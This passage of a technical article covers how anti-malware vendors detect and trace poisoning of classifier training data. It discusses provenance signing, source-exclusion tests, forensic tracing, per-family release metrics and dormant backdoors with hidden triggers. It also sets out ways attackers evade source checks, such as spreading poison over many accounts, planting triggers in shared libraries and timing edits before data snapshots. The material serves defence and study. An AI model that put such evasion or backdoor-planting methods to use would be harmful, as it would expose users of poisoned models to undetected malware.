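These checks don't help if an intruder changes the records after the vendor makes them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes using cryptography to protect the training data, the training software and the finished model from tampering.

The vendor can save a snapshot of a training set's files, labels and provenance records, hash the snapshot and sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that nothing has changed. The snapshot has to include the labels, because an intruder can relabel a malicious file without changing the file itself. NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the vendor should stop training and audit the database for changes.

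Snapshots also help against an intruder in the feed. A vendor could compare an old snapshot with the feed's current records to find relabelled files, renamed families and backdated entries. This comparison would not reveal samples that the intruder had held back from the start, since they would be missing from both. Signing data also does not remove any poison already in it.

### Training without one source

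In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues described what they believed was the first defence to filter training data using records of its origin. Earlier systems had kept such records mainly to investigate attacks afterwards.

One method that uses records of data origin assumes that poison is concentrated in certain sources. The defender groups the untrusted data by source, then trains one model on all of it and another with one group left out. The defender removes that group if the second model does better on trusted test data, then repeats the test for each remaining group. An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact, tested training examples one at a time. Testing whole groups takes far fewer training runs and makes the poison's combined effect easier to see.

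Baracaldo and colleagues judged the models by overall accuracy because they assumed the attacker wanted to make the whole model useless. They note that the method can use any other measure, and the choice matters a great deal when the attacker wants to hide one malware family. Suppose a vendor trains on four sources and has a trusted evaluation set of 20,000 files, 100 of them from one family.

| Source left out | Family's files caught, out of 100 | Errors on all other files | Overall accuracy |
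|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 86 | 99.10% |
| A | 5 | 125 | 98.90% |
| B | 7 | 97 | 99.05% |
| C | 96 | 178 | 99.09% |
| D | 6 | 76 | 99.15% |

Leaving out source C raises the family's detection rate from 6% to 96%, but overall accuracy falls by 0.01 points because C also supplies many useful files. A vendor that looked only at accuracy would keep C and drop D, which had no effect on the family's detection rate.

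The vendor could avoid discarding all of C by repeating the test on groups of contributors within it. Testing 10,000 contributors one by one would take 10,000 training runs, but if a single account were responsible, the vendor could find it in about 14 rounds by repeatedly halving the suspect group. It should also train several models for each comparison, since small differences may be due to chance.

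This test works only if the trusted set contains the files that the poisoned model misses. Ordinary samples of the family are enough to reveal a subpopulation attack, but not a backdoor.

### When no data can be trusted

Baracaldo and colleagues also have a version of their method for defenders with no trusted data. It randomly splits each source's data between training and testing. When the defender leaves a source out of training, they must also remove that source's data from the test set.

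They show why with a simulation of 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones. The boundary between the two classes should have been at 0, but the poison moved it to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training data alone brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the poisoned test points now counted as errors. When the researchers removed the source from the test data too, accuracy rose to 93%. A malware vendor can make the same mistake if it takes its test files from the feed it trains on.

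The main experiments used the version with trusted data. Each simulated device sent either only clean data or only poisoned data. On an artificial dataset with 200 poisoned points out of 1,000, the method needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280, it did almost as well as a model trained on clean data. On handwritten digits, with 20 of the 120 training images poisoned, 150 trusted images were enough for nearly perfect results.

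The method was less reliable when the researchers varied how many devices the attacker controlled and how much data each device sent. With 50 data points per device and 10% of the devices compromised, the defence lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly removing an honest source can do a lot of harm. When 30% of the devices were compromised, the defence raised accuracy from 50% to 73%. With 100 data points per device, the defence no longer helped once the attacker controlled half the devices.

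These tests used tiny datasets and a simple kind of classifier, and the attacks did obvious damage. Yang and colleagues leave testing their own attack against provenance checks to future work. There is good reason to think leaving out sources would help against a hidden malware family, but how well it works on a real feed has not yet been measured.

### From a missed file to its source

If an analyst has found malware that the classifier missed, the vendor can start from that file and look for the training data responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach.

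One method groups training files by their effect on a neural network's parameters, then makes the network unlearn a group. If the network remains just as confident in its wrong classification, the method rules that group out. If its confidence collapses, the group contains poison. The method divides and tests the remaining files until only those that caused the error are left. It tests groups because one poisoned file among thousands usually has too little effect to measure.

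Shan and colleagues tested this method on EMBER, using the clean-label malware backdoor attack by Severi and colleagues. On average, 99.2% of the files it flagged were poisoned, and it found 98.2% of the poisoned files. Each search took about an hour on one graphics processor. Spectral signatures, a method they adapted for the same task, found 15.1% of the poisoned files, and only 2.1% of the files it flagged were poisoned.

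At those rates, a search for 6,000 poisoned files would find about 5,890 of them and wrongly include about 50 unpoisoned ones. The vendor could then look up where the files came from. If nearly all of them came from one account, the vendor could block that account and examine its other submissions. If they came from hundreds of unrelated accounts but passed through one server, the server might be the problem.

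The method applies to neural networks, so a vendor that uses decision trees would need a different one. Shan and colleagues also tested whether attackers could hide their poisoned data from the search, but they did not include the malware backdoor in those tests.

Even an accurate search can't establish why someone sent a file. *TraceGuard* (2026), which concerns a filter for other kinds of data, warns against assuming that contributors meant harm because their data was removed. An account may have passed on someone else's poisoned file, or its owner may have lost control of the account.

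Later work has extended tracing to language models. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that look up documents before answering, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) applies it to models that complete computer code. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that its method caught over 90% of poisoned cases for nearly every model tested, and that tuning can keep false alarms below 10%. A rate near 10% would be much too high for accusing contributors to a malware feed.

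### How GitHub handles a shared feed

GitHub has published an unusually detailed account of how it uses other people's malware reports. Its Dependabot service warns developers when their software depends on a malicious package. In 2026, GitHub extended these warnings from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, to eight package collections by importing reports from a public database run by the Open Source Security Foundation.

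GitHub publishes the imported reports without human review, because a malicious package can steal passwords as soon as someone installs it. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes three safeguards against bad data:

- Each import has a maximum number of new reports. If a batch exceeds it, the system publishes nothing and alerts the staff. Publishing only the first part of a suspicious batch could still spread false reports.
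- Each report has a link to the exact change in the public database that introduced it.
- Staff can withdraw a whole batch in one step.

GitHub also contributes to the same database. When it tested the import on live data, more than half of the new npm reports each month were its own. Each report's origin field let GitHub discard these copies.

Ankit Kumar Honey, who leads the Dependabot team, says in Help Net Security that software should never silently repair a faulty record by guessing what its author meant. GitHub rejects such records, and Honey recommends quarantining them and telling the source. An anti-malware vendor following this advice would hold back a file with an unclear label or missing date instead of filling in the most likely value.

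GitHub's task is easier than a classifier vendor's. GitHub imports tens of records a day, whereas VirusTotal receives about a million new files. And when GitHub withdraws a false report, the warning disappears, but a vendor that deletes a poisoned file also has to retrain every model trained on it.

A limit on batch size also catches sudden floods of files better than it catches attackers who spread their submissions over time. No reasonable limit on daily volume would catch the 14 files a day that Tian and colleagues' backdoor might need.

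### Official guidance

The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones, and a signature from whoever makes each change. It also recommends removing near-duplicates and asking data suppliers to certify that their data contains no known poison.

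The guidance includes an attack on Wikipedia that resembles submitting malware just before a vendor collects its data. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a copy is made, when editors have little time to correct it. Industry researchers estimated that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies recommend making the timing harder to predict and freezing changes long enough for people to review them. A vendor of malware classifiers could likewise vary its collection dates and hold new files before training on them.

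Another part of the guidance is less useful against an attack on one family. It suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to indicate an attack. If a classifier stopped detecting one small family, its overall performance would not change dramatically, and a new family can cause an abrupt change without any attacker.

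The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging" to defend against in its AI 100-2 report, citing the impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues. To reduce the risk, NIST suggests access controls, data cleaning, and records that establish where a dataset came from and that nobody has altered it. It also recommends tools like *Poison Forensics* for attacks that get through these defenses.

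Neither document creates a legal duty. NIST calls its report "voluntary guidance", and NSA says organisations are "encouraged to adopt" its practices. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) likewise encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review them. A vendor's duties depend on the laws and contracts that apply to it. A customer could make some of these practices binding by writing them into a purchase contract.

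### Ways around the records

The easiest way around a source-level check is to use more than one account. In the straight-boundary example, the attacker could send 15 mislabelled files from each of two accounts. Removing either account would still leave 15 mislabelled files against the target family's 10 correctly labelled ones. The classifier would still miss the family, so both accounts would pass the test.

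Baracaldo and colleagues assume independent sources and leave collusion to future work. They also suggest, but did not test, a variant that starts with trusted training data and adds one source at a time. If the trusted data contained the family's 10 correct files, adding either account would make the model miss the family, so the variant would catch both. But 30 accounts with one file each would evade the variant too. To catch them, a vendor would have to recognise that the accounts belonged together, perhaps because they were opened on the same day or sent similar files.

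Poison can also arrive through honest contributors. If an attacker hid a trigger in a popular open-source library, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, hundreds of real companies would submit software containing the trigger. The records would correctly list many unrelated sources, which would make the files look more trustworthy. Comparing the files' arrival times with the library's release dates might show where a new feature came from, but analysts would need a reason to make that comparison.

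Copying creates a similar false impression of agreement. NSA recommends that developers who collect data from the web trust an item only when it appears on many sites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. This works only if the sites don't copy one another. An anti-malware vendor can use the dates of engine verdicts to look for engines that copy others. If one engine flags a file and 12 others do so over the next week, the vendor might count fewer than 13 independent opinions, although good engines can also reach the same correct verdict on their own at different times.

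Many vendors won't have all the fields in the first table. If a feed doesn't pass on who submitted each file, only the feed operator can count files by contributor. Contributors may have good reason to stay anonymous, since a submission can reveal that a company has been attacked. A stable pseudonym is a reasonable compromise, but it still lets others follow a contributor's activity over time. Changing pseudonyms every month would protect contributors better, but an attacker sending 14 files a day would look like 12 contributors a year with about 420 files each.

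A valid signature doesn't show that a label is correct. The NSA guidance makes this point about signed records attached to images and other media, which can help establish where something came from but not whether it is true. The signature will be valid even if an honest feed signs a wrong label or an intruder signs one with the feed's stolen key. A vendor still has to check some labels independently, including labels from sources it trusts.

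## What can per-family metrics catch, and what do they miss?

A vendor can build a trusted evaluation set from files it has checked independently and kept out of training. If it counts each new classifier's misses on that set by family, it can catch an attack that makes the classifier miss ordinary samples of one family. The same test also reveals when a classifier no longer detects a family even though there was no attack. It can't reveal a backdoor, because archived malware doesn't contain the attacker's trigger.

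### A release test

Before releasing a new model, the vendor runs it and the previous one on the same trusted files. Each model scores every file and flags those above a cutoff as malicious. If the new model has a looser cutoff, it will flag more files of every kind, which can hide a drop in detection of one family. The vendor therefore sets each model's cutoff so that both wrongly flag the same share of harmless files, such as 0.1%.

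Joyce and colleagues note that many uses of malware detection need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and that comparing models at such rates takes a large evaluation set. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would raise about 10 false alarms on 10,000 harmless files, and chance could easily make that 7 or 13. On 100,000 harmless files it would raise about 100, and chance would typically change that by only about 10%.

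The vendor then counts how many files of each family each model catches. An overall detection rate can hide poor results on small groups. For example, *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on malicious "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. VirusTotal caught 91% of the skills across four groups. It caught 605 of 609 that delivered malware, but only three of 33 that stole credentials, three of 18 that leaked data and one of 15 that gained extra privileges.

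The trusted malware can come from analysts' investigations, customers' incidents or published technical reports. It should include recent versions of each family, since an attacker may poison only files that resemble new versions.

### Why not test on the feed?

Setting aside a fifth of the feed for testing would take much less work. In the earlier straight-boundary example, the test set would get about four of the attacker's 20 mislabelled files and two of the target family's ten genuine ones. A poisoned model that classifies all six as benign matches four of the labels. A sound model that classifies all six as malicious matches only two, and the other four count as false alarms. The vendor would release the poisoned model because it scored better.

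Feed labels can mislead a test even without an attacker. In *AndroTruth*, which takes its labels from experts' reports, at least 42 antivirus engines flagged every sample of the Cookiethief family, but no engine flagged some samples of Gigabud. If a test labeled files harmless whenever no engine flagged them, those Gigabud samples would be labeled harmless, and a classifier that missed them would be scored as correct.

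### What is a normal miss rate?

A vendor has to know the usual miss rate to recognise an unusual one. *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) measured a macOS detector on eight families at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection ranged from 98.5% for the stealer family, which had few samples, to 100% for evilquest and lador. On Windows malware, *RawMal-TF* (2025) reports that its two best classifiers missed 1.2% and 1.5% of files on average across families.

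An older model can do far worse on the same kind of data. Košťál and Jureček ran two public classifiers on 44,607 files from the RawMal-TF families. The one trained on EMBER's 2018 data caught 42.1%, while the EMBER2024 one caught 97.6%. A vendor should therefore estimate normal miss rates from its own recent releases, preferably for each family separately. The calculations below assume a 3% miss rate for every family, a round figure that suits a current classifier.

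### How many misses should raise an alarm?

If a family has n test files and a normal miss rate p, and the misses are independent, the chance of k or more misses is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i files from n.

If the classifier misses each file with probability p = 3%, a family with 60 test files has 1.8 misses on average. An alarm set at five or more misses would go off by chance 3.4% of the time, which would be acceptable if the vendor tested only one family. With 400 such families, the vendor would get about 14 false alarms at every release.

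The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable false-alarm probability among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a release at 5% or less, each of the 400 families is allowed a 0.05/400, or 0.0125%, chance of one. A 60-file family has a 0.042% chance of eight or more misses and a 0.007% chance of nine or more, so its alarm threshold is nine. In a ten-file family, the chance of four or more misses is 0.0147%, just over the limit, so the threshold is five.

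The correction works even if misses in different families tend to occur together. It also raises the thresholds only slightly. EMBER2024 contains 2,538 families with at least ten files each, and testing all of them would raise the threshold for a 60-file family from nine to ten and leave the threshold for a ten-file family at five.

The number of files in each family has a much larger effect on what the test can detect. The table shows the chance of an alarm when a family's true detection rate falls from 97%.

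| Test files in the family | Misses that raise an alarm | Detection falls to 90% | Detection falls to 80% | Detection falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 62% |
| 60 | 9 | 14% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Per-family metrics easily catch a near-total loss of detection. In the first worked example of a missed family, the classifier missed 190 of 200 files, far above the threshold of 18. Even in a family of ten files, a drop in detection to 5% would almost certainly trigger an alarm. But an attacker who settles for getting one file in five past the classifier could go unnoticed in a small family for a long time.

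These figures treat each file as separate evidence. A classifier will usually catch all ten near-copies of a program or miss all ten, so together they provide little more evidence than a single file. Joyce and colleagues discarded near-duplicates when choosing each week's files for EMBER2024, and a vendor should do the same for its trusted set.

### Pooling small families

In EMBER2024, 4,249 of the 6,787 families have fewer than ten files, which is too few for this test. Jagielski and colleagues had the same problem when they divided their data into 400 groups, some of which had no test examples.

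A vendor can pool small families that share code, but this helps only if detection falls in all of them together. With six related families of ten test files each, if detection falls to 80% in all six, testing them separately gives about an 18% chance of at least one alarm, while testing all 60 files together gives 87%. If detection falls to 50% in only one family, that family's own test has a 62% chance of raising an alarm, but the pooled test has only a 16% chance because the other five families dilute the loss. The vendor could run both kinds of test and include the extra tests in the correction for multiple testing.

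A vendor can also pool results across releases. If it obtains ten new files from a family for each monthly release, it will have 60 results after six months, enough to notice a lasting fall in the detection rate to 80%. Retesting the same ten files each month would add very little.

Repeated testing also brings more false alarms. If each release has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 12 releases can be as high as 46%, assuming the releases are independent. To keep that chance to 5% for the whole year, the vendor would have to raise the 60-file threshold to 11. The ten-file threshold would again stay at five.

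### Comparing two models on the same files

Some files are hard for any model to classify. If the old and new classifiers miss the same two files in a family, the update has not made detection of that family worse. A paired comparison ignores such files and counts only negative flips, which are files the old classifier caught and the new one misses. Ghiani and colleagues measured negative flips in Android malware detectors, using a measure from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image recognition.

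If the normal rate of negative flips is 1%, roughly what Ghiani and colleagues found with full retraining, six flips are enough to raise an alarm in a 60-file family, and three are enough in a ten-file family. The next table assumes that the new model still misses every file the old one missed.

| Test files | Fall in detection | Chance of an alarm, counting the new model's misses | Chance of an alarm, paired comparison |
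|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% to 80% | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% to 50% | 62% | 92% |
| 60 | 97% to 90% | 14% | 24% |
| 60 | 97% to 80% | 87% | 96% |

The advantage depends on stable updates. Several incremental methods in the same study had negative flip rates of around 3%, which would put the thresholds back at nine and five. *Positive-Congruent Training* proposes penalizing a model during training when it departs from its predecessor, especially on files the predecessor classified correctly. When Ghiani and colleagues added this penalty to one incremental method, negative flips fell from 3.40% to 1.19% of the malware in one dataset, and the overall detection rate fell from 83.9% to 83.1%. A vendor might accept that loss because fewer negative flips make it easier to notice when the model stops detecting one family.

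A vendor that doesn't know its normal flip rate can compare a family's losses with its gains. If an update has no real effect on the family, a file whose verdict changes is as likely to go from missed to caught as the reverse. This test requires fewer assumptions but more evidence. With 400 families, an alarm takes at least 13 losses even when there are no gains, because the chance of 13 changes all being losses is 1/2¹³, just below the 0.0125% threshold, so a family with only ten files can never trigger one.

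Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss a slow decline. If the detection rate for a family falls three points at each of ten releases, no single comparison is likely to raise an alarm. The vendor should also compare each new model with an older one, perhaps from a year earlier.

At least one company has sought to patent a related process. *Deployment of Machine Learning Models for Discernment of Threats* describes software that finds files on which two versions of a model disagree, then compares both versions' classifications with a human's.

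Per-family miss counts are a poor way to find attacks on individual files, such as Yang and colleagues' attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. One such file would add a single miss to a 60-file family, and ordinary retraining does that too. A vendor could keep a list of especially dangerous malware and hold back any release that newly misses a file on it. The product's signatures would still catch exact copies of the missed file, but Ghiani and colleagues point out that slightly modified versions can get past a signature.

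### The blind spot: dormant backdoors

Suppose the previous model catches 58 of a family's 60 archived files. A new model with a backdoor for that family also catches 58, so it passes every test described so far. The malware's author then adds the trigger to the next version, and the new model misses nearly every copy.

Testing more archived files wouldn't reveal the attack. A test with 6,000 of them would measure more precisely how well the model detects files without the trigger, but the attack was designed not to affect that detection. A paired comparison would also miss the attack, because the two models give the same verdicts on those files.

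In the *Jigsaw Puzzle* experiments, the backdoor for the Anydown family hid 95.9% of the family's apps when they carried the trigger. F1 on files without the trigger barely changed, but Yang and colleagues calculated it over all families together, so a small drop in detection of trigger-free Anydown apps may have gone unnoticed. A per-family test might occasionally catch such a drop, but the attack can succeed without causing one, and a careful attacker would try to avoid it.

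The vendor can't try every possible trigger either. The trigger for Anydown set 17 of the classifier's 10,000 features, and there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose 17 features from 10,000.

A vendor can still test for some likely triggers. Košťál and Jureček's classifier had learned to miss malware altered by certain programs, and they conclude that only a test designed for the purpose would expose a classifier like it. For such a test, a vendor could run widely available alteration programs on its archived malware and measure how often its classifier detects the altered files in each family. This would catch a backdoor that responds to traces of those programs, but probably not one with a private trigger.

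### Evidence from the field

A vendor can observe a dormant backdoor working only on malware that carries the trigger, and it will normally get such malware only after the attacker has begun to use the backdoor. The best source is recent malware from customers' computers that has been confirmed as malicious without relying on the classifier, for example by an analyst or a later signature. The vendor can then look up how the classifier labeled each file when it first scanned it.

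Suppose analysts confirm 20 recent files from a family and find that the classifier called eight of them benign. Files often come to an analyst's attention because the classifier missed them, so the miss rate among confirmed field files from other families is a better baseline than the normal miss rate of 3%. If that baseline is 15%, the chance of eight or more misses out of 20 is 0.6%, compared with about six in 100 million at the 3% rate. Across 400 families with 20 files each, two or three would have that many misses by chance, so the result justifies an investigation but doesn't establish an attack.

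Delayed relabelling gives the vendor more files to compare. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues collected antivirus reports within 24 hours of a file's first submission and again at least 90 days later. A vendor can likewise save its classifier's first verdict on each file and later count, by family, the malware it initially labelled benign.

A high miss rate is normal among files that every engine missed at first. On those files in EMBER2024, the benchmark classifier's summary score for precision and detection was 0.57, compared with 0.90 on new families. A vendor should therefore look for one family that has a much higher share of late discoveries than before. This method takes one to three months to produce a result, and it never finds malware that all the other engines continue to miss.

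Behavioural analysis can be faster. If the classifier calls a file benign but a sandbox records it encrypting documents, the vendor can send that file to an analyst the same day. Many disagreements of this kind about related files could reveal a backdoor. The vendor shouldn't train the behavioural system on the same feed labels, because the same false labels might then mislead both systems.

A sandbox has a harder time establishing which family the classifier is missing. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) used behaviour to sort malware into 24 families and identified the correct family for 69% of 267 test files. The F1 score was 0.974 for NanoCore, which reads Windows settings in a distinctive way, but near zero for IcedID and Netwire, which had few samples.

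Drift detectors might also provide warnings. *Transcend*, a method from 2017, compares files seen in deployment with the training data to identify an ageing model before its performance falls. It might flag triggered malware as unfamiliar, but a vendor would have to test this separately, because *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

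Once a vendor has confirmed malware that contains the trigger, it can add some of those files to the trusted set. Every later release test will then check for that backdoor.

### Unstable names and new families

Wrong or changing family names can distort all these tests. *ClarAVy* (2025), the paper on the naming tool used for EMBER2024, reports that the tool wrongly assigned 168 files to the Zeus family in one test, 133 of which came from seven related families. The tool also gave the name NukeSped to 47 files from 33 other families, all of which researchers attribute to North Korean groups. Antivirus companies apparently use that name when they can't identify a more specific family.

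Some of these errors would be hard to fix, because only one engine gave the correct family name in 11.53% of the reports. A vendor's own classifier may not name families any better. A classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on 2,358 families named 68% of test files correctly, but its average over families was only 40% because it did badly on small families.

For a release test, the vendor should freeze the list of files and their family names before running the old or new model. If it later corrects a name, it should recalculate the old model's results too. Testing groups of related families alongside individual ones reduces the effect of confusion between, say, Zeus and its relatives.

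A new family has no earlier detection rate to compare with. When *PhantomCall* (2026) compared malware from 2025 with a classifier's 2024 training data, about 26–28% of the named families were new, but they accounted for only 3–5% of the named files. Another 14% of files had no family name. The vendor can compare the detection rate for a new family with the rates earlier models achieved for other families in their first month. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a system for examining a computer's memory, flags samples that look unlike any known family for an analyst to review. Either approach can show that a family needs attention, but not that an update made detection worse.

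### Innocent reasons for a drop

Known families also change, some much more than others. *FARM* (2026) tested a family classifier on later versions of known malware. It flagged a third of them as having drifted, with higher rates for the simda and upatre families than for hotbar, parite and yuner.

*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) tried to detect such changes in six families. Its method was right 92% of the time overall but wrong in 22.5% of tests on the DCRat family, and it produces no result for new families. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) found that changes were easier to see when a classifier compared two malware families. Comparing a family with harmless software often masked them. Vendors may therefore need to study families separately to understand a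 drop, even though the deployed classifier only separates malicious files from benign ones.

Running the old and new models on both archived and recent files can narrow down the cause.

| What the vendor finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models catch a family's archived files but miss its recent ones | the family has changed, or malware with a trigger is exploiting a backdoor in both models |
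| Only the new model misses the family's archived files | poisoning, forgetting, or the loss of useful training files |
| Detection falls slightly in most families | a change in the cutoff or in the harmless training files |
| The family's rate changes but no file's verdict does | files have moved into or out of the family |

The first two rows show why a drop alone can't establish poisoning. Rahman and colleagues found that incremental updates can cause forgetting, and Krisiloff's retrained model made new errors even though its overall accuracy improved. To test for forgetting, the vendor can retrain with more of the family's old files. But recovery wouldn't rule out poisoning, because extra correct labels can also outweigh poisoned ones, so the vendor needs to examine the new training data as well.

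### What to do after an alarm

If the new model hasn't reached customers, the vendor can hold it back while investigating. If customers are already using the model and are exposed to the missed family, protecting them comes first. The vendor can issue signatures for known files and return to the previous model before finding the cause.

1. **Confirm the loss.** The vendor checks the files' labels, names and feature vectors, then runs both models on a reserve set of files from the same family. It now has only one family to test, so it doesn't need the correction for 400. Five misses in 60 new files, or two in ten, would be enough at the 5% level.
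2. **Check provenance.** If the loss is real, the vendor looks at what entered or left the training set between the two versions. It searches for files labelled benign that resemble the missing family or carry a known trigger, and for sources that sent many of them.
3. **Retrain without the suspect source.** The vendor compares models trained with and without the source. Because the source may also supply useful files, the vendor has to repeat the whole release test and not just the test on the missing family.
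4. **Choose what to release.** If the family recovers and no other family suffers, the vendor can release the model trained without the source and examine that source's earlier submissions. If the family doesn't recover, the vendor should restore the source, look for another cause and keep the previous model in use.

After a rollback, the previous model may miss malware that appeared after it was trained. The vendor could run both models for a while and block a file if either one flags it. If each model has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate would be at most 0.2%.

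A rollback also helps only if the older model is clean. If the alarm came from malware found in the field that carries a trigger, the vendor should run those files through each earlier version before choosing which to restore. An attacker may have planted the backdoor many releases before using it, and the most recent version that catches the triggered files may be too old to redeploy. The vendor would then have to rely on signatures and behavioural detection until it could train a clean replacement.
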